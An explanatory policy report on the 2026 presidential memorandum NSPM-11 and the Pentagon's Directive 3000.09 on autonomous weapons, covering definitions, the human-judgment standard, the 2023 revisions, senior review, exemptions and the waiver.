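# NSPM-11 and the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

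## What an autonomous weapon is and what a Pentagon directive does

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals with artificial intelligence (AI) across American national security. Its one sentence on these weapons gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and required a review every year.

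The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that American policy allows the military to develop and use autonomous weapons, although some news reports have described the policy as a ban. The directive requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also pass realistic tests, and top officials must approve some of them before development and again before fielding. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed, or is developing, a lethal weapon that works without an operator.

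Since September 2025 the Defense Department has also been called the Department of War. The executive order *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025) made the new name a secondary title and left the old one in force wherever a statute uses it. On 22 July 2026 the House voted 216–212 for a defense bill that would give the department the new name, according to *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (Freking, 2026). This report uses "Defense Department" except when citing titles that contain the new name.

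### Who selects the target

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator." Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects to attack. A person still activates the weapon and decides where to send it, but the weapon selects which radar, truck or soldier to attack.

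Israel's Harpy drone arguably fitted this definition from the early 1990s, two decades before the Pentagon had a directive on the subject, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Harpy could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself. A newer example is Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly use AI to pick out and strike targets even where jamming has cut its radio link.

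An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets its operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, including when the weapon malfunctions. The directive classes it as a kind of autonomous weapon, though people often describe it as a halfway category. The weapon needs no permission to attack and will do so unless the operator stops it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under a supervising operator who can intervene.

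A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment. A loitering munition is a drone that can circle before it dives into its target and explodes. In the Switchblade 600's earlier versions, a human pilot flew it most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive, and the drone could keep chasing the chosen target if the radio link failed. The directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses what to attack.

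Many guided missiles belong in this class too, including some that find their target only after launch. With those, the crew chooses the target by how it fires the missile. Its tactics and procedures have to make it as likely as possible that only the intended targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The same missile, fired carelessly into a crowded shipping lane, could home in on a ship that nobody chose, so the weapon's class depends partly on how people use it.

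The "specific target group" an operator chooses must be a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A class or model of tank does not qualify. A drone sent to destroy that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while an identical drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model in the valley is autonomous. The glossary explicitly excludes broad classes, although Just Security treats the exclusion as something the directive's examples merely suggest. The glossary does not specify how far a group may scatter and still count as the group the operator chose, which is one of the disputes that the 2026 order revived.

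Outside the Pentagon, people usually sort these weapons by the human's place in a decision-making "loop." A human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of an unsupervised one. The directive uses none of these phrases, and they match its categories only roughly.

The directive's definitions also overlap, because an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. Read literally, a drone that can choose its own targets fits both definitions if its unit never intends to let it do so. The Altius may be such a drone. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on whether to engage, which is how a semi-autonomous weapon works. The directive deals with the overlap mainly through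 intended use. A weapon is exempt from the senior review as semi-autonomous only if the military does not intend it to act autonomously in any mode, and commanders may not later switch it to autonomous use without approval. The military can apply this rule within its chain of command, but outsiders cannot tell a drone's class by watching it fly.

The definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A weapon can be autonomous without any AI. Air-defense systems can qualify, and they generally run on simple software that follows fixed rules, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. Some experts also count landmines, which hit whoever steps on them without an operator choosing the target, although the Pentagon's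 directive excludes mines.

A weapon with onboard AI can also be semi-autonomous. In June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Their AI could adjust the flight path after losing the pilot's signal and could recognize and prioritize targets. But operators had picked the final target groups on their screens, so these drones count as semi-autonomous, which makes them less autonomous than a radar-hunting drone from the 1990s.

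### Weapons and targeting software

A decision-support system can shape a strike without firing anything. It gives people information for a decision, for example by flagging what matters in a mass of data, forecasting enemy movements or recommending an action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares these systems with autonomous weapons by where each fits in the cycle through which militaries attack targets. Commanders set objectives. Staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. An autonomous weapon operates only during the mission, but decision support can be used at several stages, so it may settle much about who or what gets attacked long before a weapon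 is launched.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can attack it at once, without further human action, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes no harm until a person acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully that person checks the system's output. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, which can leave the person passively approving the software's recommendations.

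For the ICRC, a support system that feeds information to a weapon is not itself an autonomous weapon if a person makes the decision. The Pentagon draws the line slightly differently. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator. As written, then, the directive covers software that proposes targets when it is part of a weapon. Software that does much the same job in a headquarters and passes a list of targets to the crew seems to fall outside it. Other Pentagon policies may cover the headquarters software, but the directive's requirements for testing and clear operator controls would not apply.

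### Memorandum, directive and statute

A presidential memorandum is an order from the President to the executive branch. It has the same legal force as an executive order and remains in force after a change of administration until a President changes it, according to the Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000). NSPM-11 went to 15 officials, including the Secretary of War and the Director of the CIA, who must carry it out consistently with existing law. It creates no right enforceable in court, so no company, soldier or campaign group could sue under it if the Pentagon missed its deadline. The President could still insist that the Pentagon comply, and Congress could question the delay.

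Directive 3000.09 ranks lower and sets policy for the Defense Department's components: the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. It does not bind the CIA or an allied army, and it affects companies that build drones only through the department's requirements for the weapons it buys. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs a directive and can replace it without a vote in Congress.

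Revising a directive is slow by default. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the department's rulebook for its own policies, allots 160 working days to reissuing a directive and 98 to a substantive change, meaning one that touches less than a quarter of the text. An optional early legal check lengthens both, and neither figure includes the drafting. NSPM-11's 90-day deadline allowed about 62 working days. The rulebook provides a faster track for policies that the President has made a priority, so the deadline was feasible on paper, but meeting it would leave less time for the rounds of comment and legal review.

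The rulebook now also limits directives to 12 pages and bars them from containing procedures. The 2023 text is about twice that long, and its guidelines for the senior review look a lot like procedures. Unless the department waives the limit, it would have to make a reissued directive much shorter and either move the review steps to another document or drop them. Under the rulebook, the Secretary can also make policy by memorandum, outside the normal process. The public ordinarily cannot read those memorandums on the department's website, so a published directive may not contain the whole policy.

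The yearly review that NSPM-11 requires is only partly new. Each Pentagon policy office already has to check its directives annually against the law and the current administration's policies. The memorandum adds the changing capabilities of AI as a reason for review.

A statute outranks both documents. It binds the President and the department, and neither can repeal it. The laws on the directive that the Congressional Research Service lists require the department to tell Congress when it changes the directive or waives the senior review, and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. They do not write the human-judgment standard into law. Under those laws alone, a Secretary could delete the standard by signing a revised directive, and would then have to explain the change to the defense committees within 30 days.

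### The law that applies to any weapon

The department cannot rewrite the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. That law covers all means and methods of warfare, including AI, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* confirms. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, attackers cannot justify skipping a feasible check by finding that the expected harm was not excessive.

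These duties fall on people, so the directive requires those who authorize, direct or operate a weapon to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. They usually know what a guided bomb is about to hit, but when they activate an autonomous weapon, they have to make the same judgments about targets it has not yet found. Blanchard and Bruun describe the legal worry as whether users can reasonably foresee and control the effects.

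The limits on a mission therefore matter, because an hour's search for radar transmitters over open water is far easier to judge in advance than a week's search for vehicles in a city. The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does. It warns that limits on where such weapons may operate and what they may attack are loosening, and it has called on states to agree on new binding rules.

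Lawyers also have to review a weapon before it reaches the battlefield. Many states do this under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and the Pentagon conducts reviews under its own rules. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review covers domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Other department directives also require these reviews, so removing the requirement from Directive 3000.09 would not by itself end them.

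## 2012 to 2023: how the human-judgment rule was written and what it requires

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. He wanted people to stay responsible for what their weapons did. While conceiving the directive, he had imagined facing news cameras the morning after an airstrike killed bystanders and telling reporters that it was tragic but the machine did it. Carter (2022) wrote in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that people would rightly find that answer immoral.

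A Pentagon working group led by Paul Scharre, then a policy official, drafted the directive. The group studied how the military had already used autonomy in weapons, what it had learned and what might come next, according to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a government paper for the international talks in Geneva. No other country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, had published a report on them with a Harvard law clinic two days before Carter signed the directive, too late to have prompted it.

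### The accidents it aimed to prevent

The directive's stated purpose includes making "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The Department of Defense's 2012 text defines these as uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (the military's orders on when to use force) allow.

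An attack that accidentally hits civilians or friendly troops is unintended. The 2018 paper adds that an attack on exactly the target the commander approved can also be unintended if the two sides agreed to a cease-fire after the approval. This is one reason the directive limits how long a weapon may take to complete an attack.

The glossary lists what can go wrong. Operators can make mistakes or misunderstand what the machine is doing. Equipment can malfunction, code can contain errors, and radio links can weaken. The enemy can jam a weapon, fool its sensors with false signals or decoys, hack it, or tamper with its parts before they reach the factory. The list ends with battlefield situations that nobody anticipated. The 2023 version kept this list almost word for word.

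The directive regulates training as well as engineering because past accidents had taught the Pentagon to worry about operators as much as software. After Patriot air-defense missiles shot down friendly aircraft, studies found that such failures often came from operator error, and that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent them.

The 2018 paper also describes the human-judgment rule as reflecting a "deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make some targeting "decisions" themselves. But as Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017, Carter told people who asked whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons that the department would not use truly autonomous systems to apply lethal force. That may have been his intention, but the directive he had signed contained a procedure for approving such weapons.

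### Why the Pentagon rewrote it

Pentagon rules require the department to update or cancel a directive within ten years, so the deadline for the first version was November 2022. Kathleen Hicks, then the Deputy Secretary, signed the new version on 25 January 2023.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives several reasons for the rewrite besides the deadline. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, found that people had misread the original. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people in the Pentagon thought the directive banned them. The war in Ukraine had also shown that jamming can cut off a remotely piloted drone from its operator, which makes a weapon that can finish its mission alone more valuable. And since 2012 the department had adopted ethical principles for AI and created an AI office, neither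 of which the original directive mentioned.

Horowitz told reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He was right about the core of the policy. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, reviewed the new text line by line and found the human-judgment clause and the definition of an autonomous weapon essentially unchanged. Some of the surrounding provisions did change.

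| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons "shall be designed" to allow it | Weapons "will be designed" to allow it |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | A timeframe the commander and operator intend | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints they intend |
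| Opponents to prepare for | "Adaptive adversaries" | Adaptive adversaries using "realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets | Force "against" unintended targets |
| Explaining the technology | No explicit requirement | Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain it |

The geographic limit is the change that most clearly tightens the rule. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can now field an autonomous weapon only if it is bounded in both time and space. He considers the new definition of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification, because it settles how much freedom a weapon can have and still count as semi-autonomous.

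The 2012 directive required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not choose new targets for itself if it lost contact with its operators. The 2023 version dropped that explicit rule. The directive's definitions still provide some protection, because a drone counts as autonomous, and generally needs senior approval, if the military intends it to pick new targets after losing its link. But the Pentagon removed the rule even though it was revising the directive partly because of jamming, which can break those links.

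### What the human-judgment clause means

The clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" covers semi-autonomous weapons too, including ordinary guided missiles. It requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise that judgment, while other parts of the directive deal with whether people are trained to exercise it and do so lawfully. The clause mentions commanders as well as operators, so some of the judgment can come from an officer who never sees the target. The judgment also concerns "the use of force," which is broader than the release of a particular missile.

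The 2018 paper explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right amount of human involvement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Less involvement is sometimes better, as with the Navy's Phalanx gun, its Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot, which can all strike incoming missiles or other projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

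"Judgment" also differs from "control." In the paper's example, an operator who controls every part of a weapon but reflexively presses a button whenever the machine recommends a strike exercises little judgment, if any. Automation can allow more judgment by taking over routine tasks and leaving the operator more time to understand the wider situation.

The paper's other example is an Air Force system that takes the controls when a plane is about to hit the ground and returns them once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the system does what the pilot wants. This is an easy case because pilots nearly always want to avoid hitting the ground. It is much harder to program in advance what a commander would want done about an unexpected vehicle at a crossroads.

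### Requirements for the weapon

The Department of Defense's 2023 text turns this general standard into a long list of requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area that its commander and operator intend, and within other relevant limits. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get more input from its operator before continuing. A drone in that situation that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it must break off the attack.

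The directive sets no numerical limit on time or area. A commander could intend a week-long search across a whole province, and a weapon that stayed within those bounds would satisfy this rule, though the attack could still be unlawful or unwise.

The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. For example, the display might show which steps the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. The weapon must give feedback on its status, and operators need clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Designers must also protect it against tampering and cyberattack.

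Since 2023 the directive has also required the technology and its data sources to be transparent, auditable and explainable to the relevant personnel. Scharre connects this addition to the rise of deep learning, which uses large neural networks and is often hard to explain. A year before the reissue, Carter wrote that it is usually impossible to retrace the steps by which an AI system reaches a conclusion. He recommended checking the data, the design process and the results of large numbers of test runs. The directive does not specify what kind of explanation is good enough, so such checks might satisfy it.

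### Testing, training and use

Testers have to examine the hardware and software and try the weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must work against "adaptive adversaries," meaning enemies who change their behavior once they have seen it in action. If a drone recognizes trucks by their shape, for example, the enemy will soon cover its trucks with nets and set out plywood decoys. Testers must also look for unanticipated behavior and cyber vulnerabilities, and check that programmers can rapidly update the AI with new data.

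Testing continues after the military starts using the weapon. The services must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests, and check that software updates have not weakened important safety features. These rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through its faster purchasing routes.

The directive sets no numerical pass mark. A sentence added to the glossary in 2023 defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It says the department does not have to seek the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets." The directive also calls for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

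The military services must certify that operators have learned what the weapon can do and how to exercise judgment when using it. They also have to review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including under enemy interference. Commanders in the field must use the weapon in a way that fits its design, its testing and the operators' training. For example, a unit should not use a weapon against trucks in a town if it has been tested only against ships.

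The legal duties stay with the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon, and the directive does not require the weapon itself to determine whether a target is lawful. The 2018 paper suggests that people can instead limit the weapon in advance, for example by confining it to the grounds of an enemy headquarters or equipping it to attack only sources of a radar signal that civilian objects do not emit.

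### The AI principles added in 2023

The department had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but nobody had explained how they related to the directive. The 2023 version makes the principles binding on AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
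- **Traceable:** the relevant personnel understand the technology and how developers built it, with methods and data they can audit.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** engineers build the AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that it is possible to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

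The principles cover only AI, so they don't apply to an older air-defense gun that follows fixed rules. Such a gun still has to meet the directive's other requirements.

### Why there is no human in the loop

Horowitz confirms that the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop," which would mean that a person approves each engagement. Carter called such wording "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible." He pointed out that many guided anti-aircraft missiles already steer themselves in the last moments before impact, using onboard sensors and software that engineers wrote years earlier, and that a person cannot take part in that process.

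The American delegation gave a broader reason at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The United States' *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) says that people shape what a weapon will do throughout its development and use, so a standard that covered only the moment of attack would miss most of their influence. They can exercise judgment when they choose the weapon, place, time and kind of target.

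Horowitz illustrates this with a series of weapons. The Phalanx normally fires under direct human control, but an operator facing more incoming missiles than a person can handle may switch it to automatic. A commander has authorized its use to defend the ship, and the operator has decided that it is time to switch.

His next example is an imagined air-to-air missile with AI targeting. A commander authorizes the attack and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target by itself. Nobody, not even the operator, can call it back, so it fits awkwardly with the "governable" principle, which requires some way to disengage a misbehaving system. The missile might satisfy the principle if it could detect its own error and abort.

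The next example is an uncrewed combat aircraft ordered to find and shoot down enemy bombers. The human judgment is the commander's decision to send it on that mission. In each example, the last human decision comes earlier than in the one before and covers more circumstances that nobody has yet seen. Horowitz calls the aircraft a harder case. He says an autonomous tank is another, because ground combat involves so many kinds of targets and surroundings. He expects such a tank to need close human oversight and a narrow mission unless AI improves substantially.

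The main question is whether one informed decision before launch is enough. Horowitz thinks it is, provided the weapon has performed well in tests and a commander remains accountable. This view is easier to accept over open ocean, where almost anything that looks like a bomber is one, than in a town, where the weapon might have to distinguish a combatant from a farmer carrying a shovel.

### The official who said otherwise

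In June 2026, within three weeks of Trump ordering the update, a Defense Department official described the directive differently in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said that the military ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that, according to Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities."

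The 2023 text does not require an operator to approve every engagement. It sets out how senior officials can approve autonomous weapons, which it defines as needing no further input from an operator once activated. That procedure would be unnecessary if an operator had to approve every engagement.

Other government documents support the plain reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the human-judgment rule does not mean a human in the loop. The rule requires a person to assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, attacking specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

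The official's statement about "critical operational decisions" could be true if it refers to authorizing the military operation as a whole, which a person always does. Horowitz thinks that officials who speak of a human in the loop often confuse this authorization with approving each attack. In that sense, the statement would be equally true of an unguided artillery barrage, and the public could not learn from it whether a person approves the targets that an autonomous weapon selects.

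People have been confused about the directive since Carter signed it in 2012. Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a blog post from that month, discussed the claim that an accountable human would decide every time a robot fired, and questioned whether the text was that clear-cut. Ten years later, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, was still correcting the same mistake. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy does promise a human in the loop for actions critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons.

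Horowitz worries that the misreading discourages the military from developing weapons its own policy allows. It can also lead people who want strict limits to think the directive already contains them.

### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch welcomed the new geographic limits in 2023 but found the directive as a whole inadequate. It had raised some of its objections with an unnamed Pentagon official at a briefing on 30 January, five days after the reissue.

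Human Rights Watch questioned the change from "shall" to "will," arguing that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, whereas "will" only suggests that something is certain to happen. The official replied that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide, which tells writers not to use "shall." This answer is convincing because the 2012 text had already used "will" for major requirements, including rigorous testing.

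The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is more substantial. The newer phrase appears six times in the 2023 text and nowhere in the old one. Scharre also considers it a softer requirement. It may be more realistic, since no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an inventive enemy. But it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and they may be under pressure to field the weapon quickly.

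Human Rights Watch also objected to the new definition of an unintended engagement, fearing that the Pentagon would no longer count unintended harm from attacks on the right target. The official said the aim was to broaden the definition. Both have a point. The new definition adds force against the wrong target that does no damage, but it limits incidental damage from a strike on the right target to unacceptable collateral damage, which the old definition also covered.

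The revisers also removed several references to losing "control" of a weapon. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that the change improved technical accuracy. In some places the new wording is arguably broader, because it covers outsiders who interfere with a weapon without taking it over. But parts of the 2012 text had referred to loss of control in general, which could include a weapon that malfunctioned without being hacked. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both mental judgment and the physical ability to stop a weapon. The group wants two bans that the directive does not contain, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on weapons that lack meaningful human control, the stricter standard that many states favor for a treaty.

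Its most important objection is that neither version explains what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who determines it. The United States replies to the first part that a fixed level would be wrong for some weapons and soon out of date for others. That is a fair argument against one rule for every weapon, but it does not rule out a minimum. For instance, the drafters could have required that someone know roughly what kinds of people and objects are in an area before activating a weapon there.

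The 2023 text partly specifies who must verify that a weapon allows appropriate human judgment. When a weapon needs senior review, the reviewing officials must do so. For other weapons, the military service or agency developing them is mainly responsible. Scharre, who led the drafting of the original directive, said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that it gave the department a process for thinking about these weapons but did not settle its overall policy on autonomy and human control.

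## 2023: how a weapon is reviewed, exempted or waived

The process Scharre described centers on the senior review, in which top officials approve a weapon in two rounds. The Department of Defense's 2023 text contains four exemptions from this review and lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive it for urgent military need.

### The two approvals

Three officials must all agree to each approval. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both. Before development, the third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Before fielding, it is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office oversees how the Pentagon buys and maintains weapons.

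Formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon moves from maturing a technology to engineering a product. For smaller programs, it begins after a preliminary design review. Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments need no senior approval. Breaking Defense reported in February 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous programs were still experimental. They included the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with piloted ones, and the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter.

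Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The definition covers prototypes, so a service could not skip the second approval for a drone it sent into combat just because the drone was a prototype.

The officials have to verify different things at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it, given how the military plans to use the weapon | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, tactics and training allow it |
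| Limits on an attack | The weapon will stay within the intended time, area and other limits, or else stop or get more input | No separate item |
| Risk to others | The design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
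| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that programmers can quickly correct unintended behavior |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

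The first approval is mostly about designs and plans, and the second mostly about evidence. The amount of testing depends on how much harm a mistake could do, so a drone carrying explosives should need more testing than one that only jams radios.

The item on risks to non-targets was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls it an important addition because much of the concern about these weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. The item appears only in the list for development. The officials who approve fielding have a partly overlapping duty to check that tests took account of unintended engagements. They do not have to verify separately that the finished weapon spares bystanders as its designers promised.

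### How a weapon gets to the reviewers

A military service or agency that wants approval applies to the Under Secretary for Policy. Scharre points out that the 2012 version did not make clear where to send a request. It also did not require anyone in the procurement system to ask whether a weapon needed the review. The 2023 version directs the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to add that question to the procurement rules. A program that considers its weapon exempt is supposed to record that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding.

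The 2023 version also created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Its members come from the Joint Staff, the AI office, the operational testing office, and the offices of the general counsel and the three under secretaries. All must be government employees or active-duty service members.

The group supports the senior officials but does not make decisions. Horowitz told reporters that its job is to "put the paper package together," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. It also advises services that ask whether a weapon needs the review and what problems might come up. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the group seemed useful because the issues are so technical, but that much would depend on who sat on it.

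The services do not have to consult the group, and the text does not specify who makes the final decision on whether a weapon is exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for clarity on this point. Under this wording, a service that wants a weapon quickly could also class it as exempt.

### When a changed weapon has to return

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from those reviewed that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A service that turns an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one also needs both approvals, unless the new version fits an exemption.

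These rules matter most for AI that engineers keep retraining. CSIS warned in 2022 that the review could become an "insurmountable" barrier if a weapon had to repeat it after every software update. It suggested that officials instead approve the procedures for gathering new training data and testing updates, and list in advance which new features would require another review.

The 2023 text does not mention retraining in its rules for repeat reviews, but it leaves room for it. The original approval would probably still cover a drone retrained on fresh pictures of the same tanks, but probably not one taught to attack fuel trucks as well. Much depends on how broadly officials word the approval. Even updates that need no new signatures must go through appropriate testing.

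### The four exemptions

The following weapons do not need the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, that have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and attack materiel targets, meaning equipment, for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. They may protect fixed installations with personnel, or platforms such as ships with people on board. The weapon can be at the site it protects or connected to it by a network.
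3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and attack materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, in line with the department's separate policy on non-lethal weapons. Some forms of electronic attack, such as jamming, belong here.

A time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack has more incoming weapons than defenders can handle one by one. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on human judgment, testing and legal review.

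None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets. But limiting targets to equipment only partly protects people because, as Breaking Defense notes, enemy tanks usually have people inside.

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. The Department of Defense's 2012 text exempted supervised weapons only for static defense of staffed installations and onboard defense of crewed platforms. Scharre explains that this kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Under the 2023 text, the supervisor can be far away. If jamming cut the link to the weapon, the supervisor could neither see what it was doing nor stop it. The new exemption does not address a lost link, but Breaking Defense reads it as letting the weapon fire anyway, which could save a base during a missile attack or cause an accident if the weapon had made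 a mistake.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new, and it is looser than the one for crewed ships. Scharre noticed that it does not require the defense to be local or the attack to be time-critical or saturating. Kallenborn imagined a robot dog carrying supplies, with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If the robot wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fire on the tanks, even though the cannon had never needed senior approval. He said that in enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as "defending" the vehicle that carries it.

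That is a very broad reading of "defense". A unit that deliberately sent the robot toward the tanks would be attacking, and the directive requires commanders to get approval before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption. But it sets no limit on distance or timing that would settle disputes about what counts as defense.

### What the directive does not cover

Some systems are outside the directive altogether, so even its general requirements do not apply to them:

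- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, whether or not they have a crew
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded explosive ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Horowitz said in 2023 that several other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to cover them in this one.

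The exclusion for unarmed platforms covers surveillance drones until they are armed. Human Rights Watch recalls criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed. The 2023 rules partly address that problem by explicitly requiring the senior review when an existing system is modified to become an autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies.

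### The waiver

Any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. The 2012 version joined the officials' titles with "and," which suggested that they had to ask together, but the 2023 version uses "or." Scharre calls the provision an escape clause from the approval process. The directive does not define "urgent military need," set an end date for a waiver or require the officials to review the weapon after the emergency.

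A waiver removes the two approvals and the list of things that the officials must verify, but the rest of the directive still applies. The weapon must allow appropriate human judgment and go through testing, and the service must train its operators. Legal review is also still required, because the directive includes it in a separate section as well as in the senior officials' list.

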